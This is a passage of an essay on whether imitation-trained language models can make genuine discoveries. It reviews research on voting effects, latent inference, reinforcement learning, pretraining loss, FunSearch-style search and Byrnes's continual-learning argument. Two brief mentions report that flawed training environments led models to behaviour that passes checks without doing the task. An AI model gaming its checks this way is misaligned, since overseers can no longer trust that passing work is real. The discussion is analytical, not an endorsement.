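So the vote is right 64.8% of the time, which is better than any single player, and with 101 such players it would be right about 98% of the time. A model that imitated the three players perfectly would score 60% at $\tau = 1$, but close to 64.8% at a very low temperature. Its answer probabilities would then lie outside the convex hull of the teachers' probabilities, because any average of players who each choose the good move 60% of the time also chooses it 60% of the time.

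Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each player were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time. If the players always made the same mistakes, voting would have no effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from the website Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the next characters in written records of games, without giving them a board or the rules, and restricted each model to games by players below a certain rating. They measured each model's strength against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

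A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not get past that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its teachers were too alike. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves in the third dataset varied less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. Voting seems to raise a model only to the level of what its teachers jointly know.

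Lowering the temperature cannot produce a move that no teacher would consider. If $f_i(y \mid x) = 0$ for every teacher, the average is zero, and zero to any positive power is still zero. A real network always gives such a move a little probability because of how it generalises, but lowering the temperature shrinks that probability further. This is a serious problem for breakthroughs, which usually begin as minority opinions. If one researcher in a hundred would propose the right idea and the other ninety-nine agree on a wrong one, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the right idea's chance from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

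### Joining what different teachers know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, studied two further ways past the ceiling. One drops the assumption that all teachers are equally likely to answer each question. Lawyers write most of the text about law. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 80% of the text in their own field. Each of them scores 70% on an even mixture of questions. A perfect imitator of the text scores

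$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

in both fields, even at $\tau = 1$. The condition is that people write more about things they understand, which is perhaps more true of mathematics than of politics.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew part of it. They then trained a small language model on the experts' paragraphs. Even when each expert knew between 1% and 10% of the facts, the model could get nearly all the facts right if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their specialities.

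Their last experiment used questions whose answers no expert knew. One expert might know who somebody's teacher was, and another where that teacher was born, but no expert had combined the two facts. The literature on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was divided in the same way before Don Swanson connected the two halves. The model got 34% of these questions right when it had to answer immediately, against 20% for a shortcut based on simple statistics. It got over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step, because doing so splits the problem into two questions that some expert can answer.

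Accuracy also rose when the training data contained more worked examples of combining two facts. That suggests the model had to learn how to combine facts as well as the facts themselves, and human writing contains many such examples. The experiment is a simple model of the second grade of novelty, in which someone applies a known idea in a new setting. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery, where nobody has the skill to begin with.

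### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also work out a fact that no teacher stated and no pair of statements implies. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and a "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When asked to name the hidden city, models trained this way were right 56% of the time on average across five such cities. They could also often pick out a typical food from the right country.

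In other tasks using the same method, models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function that connected them, even an unusual one like $x + 883$, and could compute its inverse. Models trained on individual coin flips gave some indication of whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those two rates apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models made these inferences while training was changing their weights. Putting the same kind of examples in the context window worked much less well, at least when the model had to answer without reasoning step by step.

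Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, and their models are now several generations old. The models also inferred only a limited kind of new knowledge. They had already learned concepts such as "Paris" and addition, and they used the training data to select a hypothesis from those they could already express. A lot of science works this way, and the same process would have let a model find the gravitational constant from other people's measurements. But these results aren't evidence that a model can construct a hypothesis that its existing concepts cannot express.

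### What next-token training makes difficult

The experiments so far mostly test whether a model can give a correct answer. Research also requires ideas that differ from each other and from what has already been published. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues argue that predicting one token at a time is a poor way to learn to produce such ideas. They start with the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever invents the joke needs to have it in mind before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

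They reduced this to a task about families. The model is trained on triplets of the form "child, sibling, parent" and has to produce new ones that are correct for the same families. The sensible method is to choose a parent first and then any two of their children. But a model that predicts the tokens in order predicts the parent only after seeing both children, which makes the parent trivial to predict, so the model never learns to plan it. It has to learn each pair of siblings separately instead. For $m$ parents with $n$ children each, the number of examples it needs grows like $mn^2$ rather than $mn$. With 10 parents and 100 children each, it needs on the order of 100,000 examples rather than 1,000.

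Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were correct, different from each other and absent from the training data. On the two tasks that involved finding connections, training a two-billion-parameter model to predict several tokens at once raised this share nearly fivefold. The models that predicted one token at a time failed mostly by repeating their training data.

This is a real weakness, but Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as inefficient use of data rather than an impossibility, and they expect the gap to shrink as training sets grow. Their tasks are also tiny, and they did not test reinforcement learning or step-by-step reasoning. They built tasks for two of Boden's categories, combination and exploration, but not for transformation. So the sceptic can cite the paper as evidence that imitators are worse at combining ideas than they need to be, but that is almost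 the opposite of the premise that combination is the one thing they can do.

### What the training text leaves out

The most careful sceptical argument concerns the contents of the training data. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that statistical learning generalises to new samples from the distribution it learned from, whereas the most important discoveries fall outside it. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. But they don't test this, and many of Shechtman's human colleagues were hostile to his finding for years.

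Bisht and colleagues make a stronger point about failures. Journals mostly publish what worked, so a model learns little about what scientists tried and abandoned. In one study they cite, a machine learning model trained partly on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists. They accept that models can connect distant fields, and they do not extend their argument to mathematics, where a checker can quickly show which attempts fail.

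A branch of theory called language generation in the limit studies how much a learner can do with examples of success alone. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes the game it uses. An opponent secretly picks one language from an endless list and reveals its strings one at a time. The player has to reach a point after which everything they say is in the language and new. A player who has seen 4, 8 and 12 cannot tell whether the "language" is the multiples of 4, the even numbers or all whole numbers, but 16 is a safe answer in each case. Identifying the language is mostly impossible, yet a winning strategy for producing new strings always exists. Results of this kind concern the information in the examples, so any impossibility applies to every architecture, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes.

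The safe player in the example may never say an odd number, even if odd numbers are allowed. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, study this tension between being right and covering the whole language. They show that letting the player keep making occasional mistakes can increase coverage when the opponent permanently withholds a large part of the language. Scientists are in a similar position, because much of nature is never observed. But the list of possible languages is fixed before the game begins, so in Wiggins's terms these theorems are about finding new members of a conceptual space, and don't cover changes to its rules.

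### A bound on discovery

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often a model will produce true statements that its training data do not contain. They began with an old method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird is a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, $\hat\mu$, estimates how much of the truth is missing from the data.

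Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this in 2024 to show why models make things up. They assumed that each document contains one statement, the training data contain no false statements, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last two assumptions make discovery essentially impossible for any learner, human or machine, because they leave no reason to prefer one untested idea to another.

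Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replaced the last assumption. They suppose that some unseen statements form a "frontier", where each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true given the training data. For a model whose probabilities are well calibrated, and ignoring terms that become small for large datasets, the expected chance $P$ that an output is a discovery then satisfies

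$$\alpha\,(1-\rho)\,\hat\mu \;\lesssim\; P \;\lesssim\; \beta\,\hat\mu,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the model's unseen outputs that fall outside the frontier, among the hopeless ideas. If $\hat\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, between 1% and 10% of outputs would be discoveries. They would come with falsehoods. When frontier statements have a 10% chance of being true, the model produces nine false ones for every true one.

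The researchers tested the prediction by fine-tuning two open-weight models to propose materials with given properties. The models were trained on a November 2024 snapshot of a database and had to produce exact formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. They made more discoveries when more of the chemical systems (combinations of elements) in the training set occurred only once, even when the researchers held the number of different systems constant. A similar experiment with edits to DNA sequences had the same result. When test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training set, false proposals became more common along with true ones. Repeating the training data three or five times removed the benefit, as the theory predicts if repetition spoils the model's calibration.

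The bound is weaker than it looks, because it limits the chance of a discovery per attempt but not the number of attempts. It also loosens as calibration gets worse, until it rules out very little. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a real science.

The new materials are combinations of familiar elements, so they are first-grade discoveries on the scale used earlier. The theorem treats all statements on the frontier alike, whether or not thinking of them requires a new concept. The sceptic's premise would follow from this theory only if $\beta$ were close to zero for statements that require a new concept, and nothing in the theory implies that it is.

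## What reward and search add to imitation

The limits so far apply to a model that has only learned to match its training text. Developers now also reward models for answers that work, and run them inside programs that produce thousands of candidates and keep the best. If either practice yields ideas that were not in the training text, current AI systems do more than imitate, and the sceptic's first premise is false, whether or not the second is true.

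### Training against a checker

Take the number 8633 again, the product of 89 and 97. Reinforcement learning on the task of factorising it would go roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with some reasoning and a final pair of numbers.
2. A checker multiplies each pair. An attempt scores 1 if the product is 8633 and neither number is 1, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each attempt's score with the average of the eight.
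4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.
5. It moves on to other problems, and the model's next attempts come from the adjusted weights.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, attempt $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. The formulas for the direction in which training pushes the weights, leaving out technical refinements, make the difference from imitation clear:

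$$\text{imitation: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \qquad \text{reward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Imitation training averages over text that people wrote, while reward training averages over the model's own attempts. An attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, determines whether its probability rises or falls and by how much. When the task is to factor a number, the checker can reward an answer that no person has written, because it only has to multiply the proposed factors, which is much easier than finding them. Training on school and competition mathematics is a weaker example, because the checker usually compares the final answer with a known one, so only the reasoning can be new.

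The best-known precedent is Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of human players and then improved by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who had won. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Reward can make such a rare move common if it leads to wins, whereas lowering the temperature of an imitator would have made it even rarer.

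But reward can reinforce a move only after the model has produced it. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would need, on average, about 125,000 groups of eight to succeed once. Developers can start with easier problems and work up, but researchers disagree about how far this takes a model beyond its starting point.

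### Whether reward creates ability or sharpens it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave both many attempts at each problem. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of passing is

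$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each problem 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average, compared with 5% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model averages 99.4%, while the trained model still gets only 50%.

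Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, mostly with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In a separate training run, success on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while success within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

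With enough attempts, a model will sometimes guess a number correctly, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest questions by hand. Of 25 hard grade-school questions that the base model answered correctly, it used sound reasoning at least once on 24. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. The evidence that the trained models' reasoning was already probable under the base model is weaker, because it comes from only two competition problems.

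In the same study, fine-tuning a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, which developers call distillation, extended the range of problems the small model could solve. Distillation is a form of imitation, so imitation, unlike reward, added abilities in these experiments. That makes it harder to use the study as evidence against imitators. However, distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, and no such teacher exists for an unsolved research problem.

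Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* (2025) that it can. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles, with measures to stop its outputs becoming too uniform. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The improvement was largest on tasks where the original was weakest. On tasks the original already did well, the range of problems the model could solve sometimes still narrowed. The original had also already learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, so it was not a pure base model.

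In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model could not have seen them before. They taught a model each function separately, then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer chains than any in its training. It could also apply the skill to a different kind of task if it already knew that task's basic operations. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems produced none of these abilities. Because the functions were invented, it is hard to argue that the model had already picked up the ability from its training text. However, the model learned a way of joining known operations, which is recombination even in the strict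 sense.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sharpening" a model means. If a proof needs twenty steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts, because $0.5^{20} \approx 0.000001$. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. It would be correct to say that reward merely sharpened the model at each step, but the base model would not have produced the proof in any realistic number of attempts. Pass@k also overstates how useful base models are in practice, since one correct answer among 256 helps only someone who can identify it.

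### How much of a model's ability comes from prediction

Figures the labs published in late 2026 bear on the same dispute at a much larger scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposed that labs track how well their base models predict unseen text and use this measure to agree on safety limits.

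The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average per-token value, on a test text, of the same logarithmic penalty that training minimizes. OpenAI computes it on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The model at 0.76 gives a typical correct token a probability of about 47%, compared with about 37% for GPT-3.5. That is a surprisingly small difference between an early chatbot and a system that settles open problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

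METR analysed the 13 models for which OpenAI released figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that their pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. So base models got much better at prediction in the same year that AI began to solve famous problems, as one would expect if Pachocki is right. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw suggests a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. That would change how fast we should expect future progress to be, but not when the base models improved.

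In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which happens later. His best evidence is a set of OpenAI models, with figures given in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-4o has a loss near 0.904 and scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, also has a loss near 0.904 but scores 142.5. A later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

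*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but still scored lower, at 137. It also reports Kaplan's worry that capping only pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

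The pattern is similar over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models. However, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which may distort the comparison, and it admits that the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which didn't use loss data, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and also traced it to reasoning models.

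In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in reasoning models comes from something other than better prediction. He measured how well the base models of 19 open-weight reasoning models predicted text written after their training data ended, then fitted a linear regression of capability score on log-perplexity and release date. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%, allowing for statistical error) did not depend on better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

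These comparisons cannot separate reward from other kinds of later training. Some of Ivanov's half may come from distillation, for example, which is also imitation. Capability indexes also consist mostly of questions with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, holds, much as Yue and colleagues do, that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The loss data do not rule this out, but they do show that later training makes a very large practical difference, so describing current models as text predictors leaves out much of how they became capable.

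The sceptic's argument has a problem whichever lab is closer to the truth. If Kaplan is right about the importance of reinforcement learning, much of what current models can do did not come from imitating people, and the argument's first premise is at best half true. If Pachocki is right that most of their intelligence comes from prediction, then models that learned mainly by prediction produced the mathematical results of 2026, which makes it harder to believe that an imitator can only rearrange what it was given.

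### Search with a language model inside it

Both possibilities leave some doubt about whether a pure imitator can produce anything new, because the leading models have had so much other training. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's 2023 system that found a larger cap set, is a cleaner test. Its language model learned to write code by prediction, was never trained with reward, and kept the same weights throughout the search.

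The researchers had the language model write functions for building cap sets instead of asking it for a cap set directly. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points to choose from. They wrote a simple program that adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any point that would complete a line of three. The model's function set the priorities. A second program ran each function, checked the resulting set and counted its points. The best functions went into a database, and the next prompt showed the model a couple of them and asked for an improved version. The search kept several separate populations of functions so that one early success would not displace all the others. Most of the functions were useless, but the search eventually reached the set of 512 points, when the largest known had been 496.

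This is variation and selection in software. The model proposed changes to a program that were more sensible than random edits, and the checker selected among them. So a system can go beyond what was known to the people its model learned to imitate, even if the model itself never changes. For someone who wants the result, it matters little whether the model or the whole system gets credit for the novelty.

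AlphaEvolve, a successor, uses Google's Gemini models to write and revise Python programs that can run to hundreds of lines. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano spent several months in 2025 testing it on math problems with colleagues at Google DeepMind. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of the results in a few months. The team took a day or two for each, often without being experts, which is impressive. However, all 67 were problems where a program could score the answers, and most of the improvements belong in the first grade of novelty, new results by known means. Tao also warned that AI successes in mathematics generally sit in "a big sea of unreported failures".

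A later AlphaEvolve run led five mathematicians to a structure they hadn't asked it to find. They were studying permutations, the possible orderings of a deck of cards, and wanted pairs of orderings with the largest possible "d-invariant", which measures roughly how complicated the network of orderings between the two is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and wrote about 50 lines of code. One of the mathematicians, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that when the number of cards was a power of two, the program could be simplified to about five lines. The team then studied the orderings the program had picked out and found that they formed an enormous hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. Another member of the team said that the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years.

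The search found the hypercube, but people recognised that it was interesting, so the example is weak evidence that search finds new ideas by itself. The score measured only the d-invariant. If the mathematicians had just wanted a high score, they would have recorded the number and moved on, and nobody would have learned about the cube.

People can also do the checking from the start. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu asked ChatGPT about a 42-year-old question on whether a popular optimisation method always settles on an answer. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful correct steps. Ryu kept those steps, fed them back in a new prompt, and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. This is the same loop as FunSearch, with an expert in place of the scoring program. An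 expert can pick out a promising step from a failed proof that a right-or-wrong checker would reject, but can't read millions of attempts.

### Pairing ideas at random

All of these systems start from a problem someone has posed. The essayist Gwern Branwen has proposed a way for a model to look for ideas nobody asked about. He observes that people often have insights while their minds wander, whereas a language model does nothing between questions. In his "daydreaming loop", a background program keeps drawing random pairs of concepts from the model's memory. One model looks for a non-obvious connection between the two concepts, and a second model discards the results that aren't valuable. The rest go back into memory and can be drawn again in later pairs.

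With 100,000 concepts there are about five billion pairs. A program that went through the whole list would eventually reach fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Branwen doesn't think the list can be shortened much, because the connections that look least likely may be the important ones. He guessed, by comparison with people, that the extra searching might cost up to twenty times as much as ordinary use, and called this a "daydreaming tax". Few customers would pay it, but a lab might if it could train its next models on the results.

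The main obstacle is probably the critic's error rate, though, rather than the compute needed to generate the pairs. Suppose one pair in a million yields a valuable idea, and the critic accepts 99% of valuable ideas and 1% of the others. Out of every million pairs, it will accept about one good idea and 10,000 bad ones. For half of the accepted ideas to be good, it would have to accept only about one in a million bad ideas. A proof checker can be that reliable, but a language model asked whether an idea is interesting almost certainly can't. Running it on more pairs wouldn't help, because it would accept more bad ideas along with the good ones.

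Reward and search can take a system well past what its teachers wrote, but only where something can recognise success, whether that is a program, an experiment or a person with good judgement. This was true of reinforcement learning, FunSearch and Ryu's conversations with ChatGPT. A faulty check does harm, because training then reinforces behaviour that passes the check without succeeding at the task, as seems to have happened in Anthropic's flawed environments. Where a field has no reliable check, the obvious substitute is a critic model that has learned from human text which ideas people admire. Such a critic would be useful for filtering out nonsense, but one trained in the 1840s would probably also have rejected handwashing, as many doctors did.

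## Whether a model can build on concepts it has just invented

Even if a search finds a new concept and someone recognises it as a good one, a new field needs many such concepts, and most of them make sense only to people who already understand the earlier ones. In continual learning, a system gains lasting knowledge and concepts as it works, each building on the last. Dwarkesh Patel called language models' lack of it a "huge huge problem", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed.

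In 2026 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes used this gap to make an argument that is harder to answer than the claim that imitators can only recombine existing ideas. He mainly questions whether a model can build on a new idea to reach the next one, so a model that occasionally has a new idea would not refute him.

### Byrnes's argument

Write $\theta_n$ for an agent's weights after $n$ experiences, and $s_n$ for the text and files it keeps outside them. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a learning rule $U_n$ uses each new experience $e_n$ to update both:

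$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

In a deployed model, only $s$ normally changes. Byrnes thinks that no change to $s$ can do the work of a change to $\theta$ when the thing to be learned is a new field. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A new field is a tower of concepts, each of which makes sense only to someone who understands the ones below it.
2. Understanding a concept well enough to build on it takes a lasting change in the learner, which for a neural network means a change in its weights.
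3. A deployed model's weights do not change.
4. Notes in the context window are no substitute, because the model has to make sense of them afresh for every token it writes, using a fixed number of layers.
5. Imitation training cannot get round this. It produces a network with fixed weights, which would have to reproduce in its temporary activity what years of learning do to a brain.

So a model trained by imitation cannot go on learning as people do, however well it imitates a person when its training ends. Byrnes gives the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes expects a model to be good at imitating Joe as he was before the month and as he was after it. But he doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has written about. He thinks the same is true of models trained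 by reinforcement learning.

Byrnes makes an exception for very short periods. Reading examples in the context window can have much the same effect as a few small weight updates, so he accepts that future models might match what a room full of geniuses could do in a minute, since people can't absorb many new concepts in that time either.

He warns readers not to take the argument as a claim that language models are weak. He thinks they have captured deep and wide knowledge, and that their training text covers so much that they can do a great deal without concepts from outside it. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, but he isn't certain, and he says this argument doesn't show that they won't.

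### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's main example of a tower is linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. He imagines a language model whose training text contains nothing about the subject or anything that depends on it. Someone puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks it difficult questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, and that adding Arthur Cayley's working notes would make no difference. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote.

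Byrnes's prediction depends on how the network processes text. To produce a token, a model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out about the current token and earlier ones. Recognising a concept that is already in the weights takes little computation. A new concept takes several layers, and any concept defined in terms of it needs further layers after that. If a hypothetical model had 100 layers and needed ten for each new concept, it could stack at most ten concepts before it had to write a token. It would then start again at the bottom layer, with the same weights. A reader has to understand matrix multiplication before eigenvectors make sense, and Byrnes thinks a single pass through the layers is too short to get from the first to the second.

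One commenter replied that the model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. The token produced at the last layer becomes input for the first layer of the next pass. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, that allows up to $T \times L$ steps in sequence instead of $L$, or 100,000 steps for a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens. However, only the choice of tokens carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. Each choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$, whereas the model's activity at each layer consists of thousands of numbers.

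The commenter thought a clever model could work within that limit by writing explanations that suit its own early layers, perhaps with analogies to things it already knows. The model stores its activity for text it has already read, so later passes could use a good explanation of "matrix" much as if it were in the weights. Byrnes answered that a model's notes are only more text, like an extra chapter of the textbook, and that good textbooks already contain such explanations. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

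That is a very strong claim, since one suitable text would refute it. In each pass, the model only needs to grasp enough of the subject to write a useful next token. Abreu and colleagues' small model did much better once it could write down an intermediate step. Similarly, a model might look up a definition, apply it to the problem, write down the result and move on. But following definitions is easier than having the intuition needed to extend a subject. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle simulate any computer by writing out the steps, but says it could do so without understanding what the computer was doing.

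The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, and that learning to predict text might never teach them to write such notes. Reinforcement learning might, because it rewards whatever works. If a task is so long that a model has to learn something early to succeed later, training will favour models that write usable notes, notice when they have misunderstood something and try another explanation. The commenter expected this to be messy and inefficient, but pointed out that people were also slow to develop linear algebra. By the end, the commenter was slightly less confident that a good enough explanation could exist, and another participant found Byrnes's point about layers convincing.

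Other readers objected that the problem Byrnes describes might come from the architecture rather than from imitation, because a fixed number of layers limits a network no matter how developers trained it. A network that carried a very large internal state from one token to the next would not have the same limit. Byrnes agrees that such a network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but he doesn't believe that training would ever produce one that does, or that it would be affordable to run.

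### Imitating a learner while it improves

AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Byrnes imagines training it up to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and saving a copy at every stage. Developers then train an ordinary network on the record of this improvement, freeze its weights and have it continue the improvement. Byrnes's question is whether it could reach 3500, where its expected score against the 2500-rated version would be about 99.7%.

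Byrnes is very confident that a real network trained to imitate AlphaZero's progress could not continue it. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could, because it would find the program that produced the progress and run it forward. A real network can only approximate that program as well as its layers allow. In his view, the only practical way to find out what millions of weight updates would do is to carry them out, and a system that does so is no longer just imitating.

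Gwern Branwen, who proposed the daydreaming loop, thought Byrnes overrated the difficulty. A Go position, with a value estimate for each of the board's 361 points, takes up several hundred tokens, so a context window of 200,000 tokens can hold about 200 positions. A language model could write out its 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, use them to correct its estimate of the starting position, and then train on the correction. Byrnes had no particular objection, because training on the correction changes the model's weights.

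Cole Wyeth, whose doubts about AI discoveries came up earlier, took the other side here. He first called the AlphaZero claim "certainly false", then explained that he had not realised it covered future imitation learners. He said these would succeed if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero did. More broadly, he argued that because people learn, a system that imitated a person faithfully for long enough would have to learn too.

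Some researchers have tried to train networks this way, on records of another system's learning, and report that the student network can then learn new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes harshly criticizes most of this work. He has not seen a student discover a strategy better than anything its teacher demonstrated. If you watch a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat the boss, but not how to learn. A commenter who had defended one of the papers admitted misreading its main graph.

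Another commenter had more success with a tiny example, training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Its training runs were 50 choices long, but it kept learning sensibly up to the hundredth choice. So imitation can capture some ways of learning. But this method does little more than keep an average for each machine, and AlphaZero's way of learning is vastly more complicated.

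Chess may also be an unusually favourable case for Byrnes. AlphaZero's skill is spread over a huge number of weights, and nobody can write it down. Mathematicians write down new concepts with definitions and examples, so students can learn in a year what took their predecessors generations to develop. The comparison with AlphaZero therefore shows how hard it is to imitate learning that leaves no explanation behind, but we can't infer from it how much of a new concept notes can convey.

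### The sealed box

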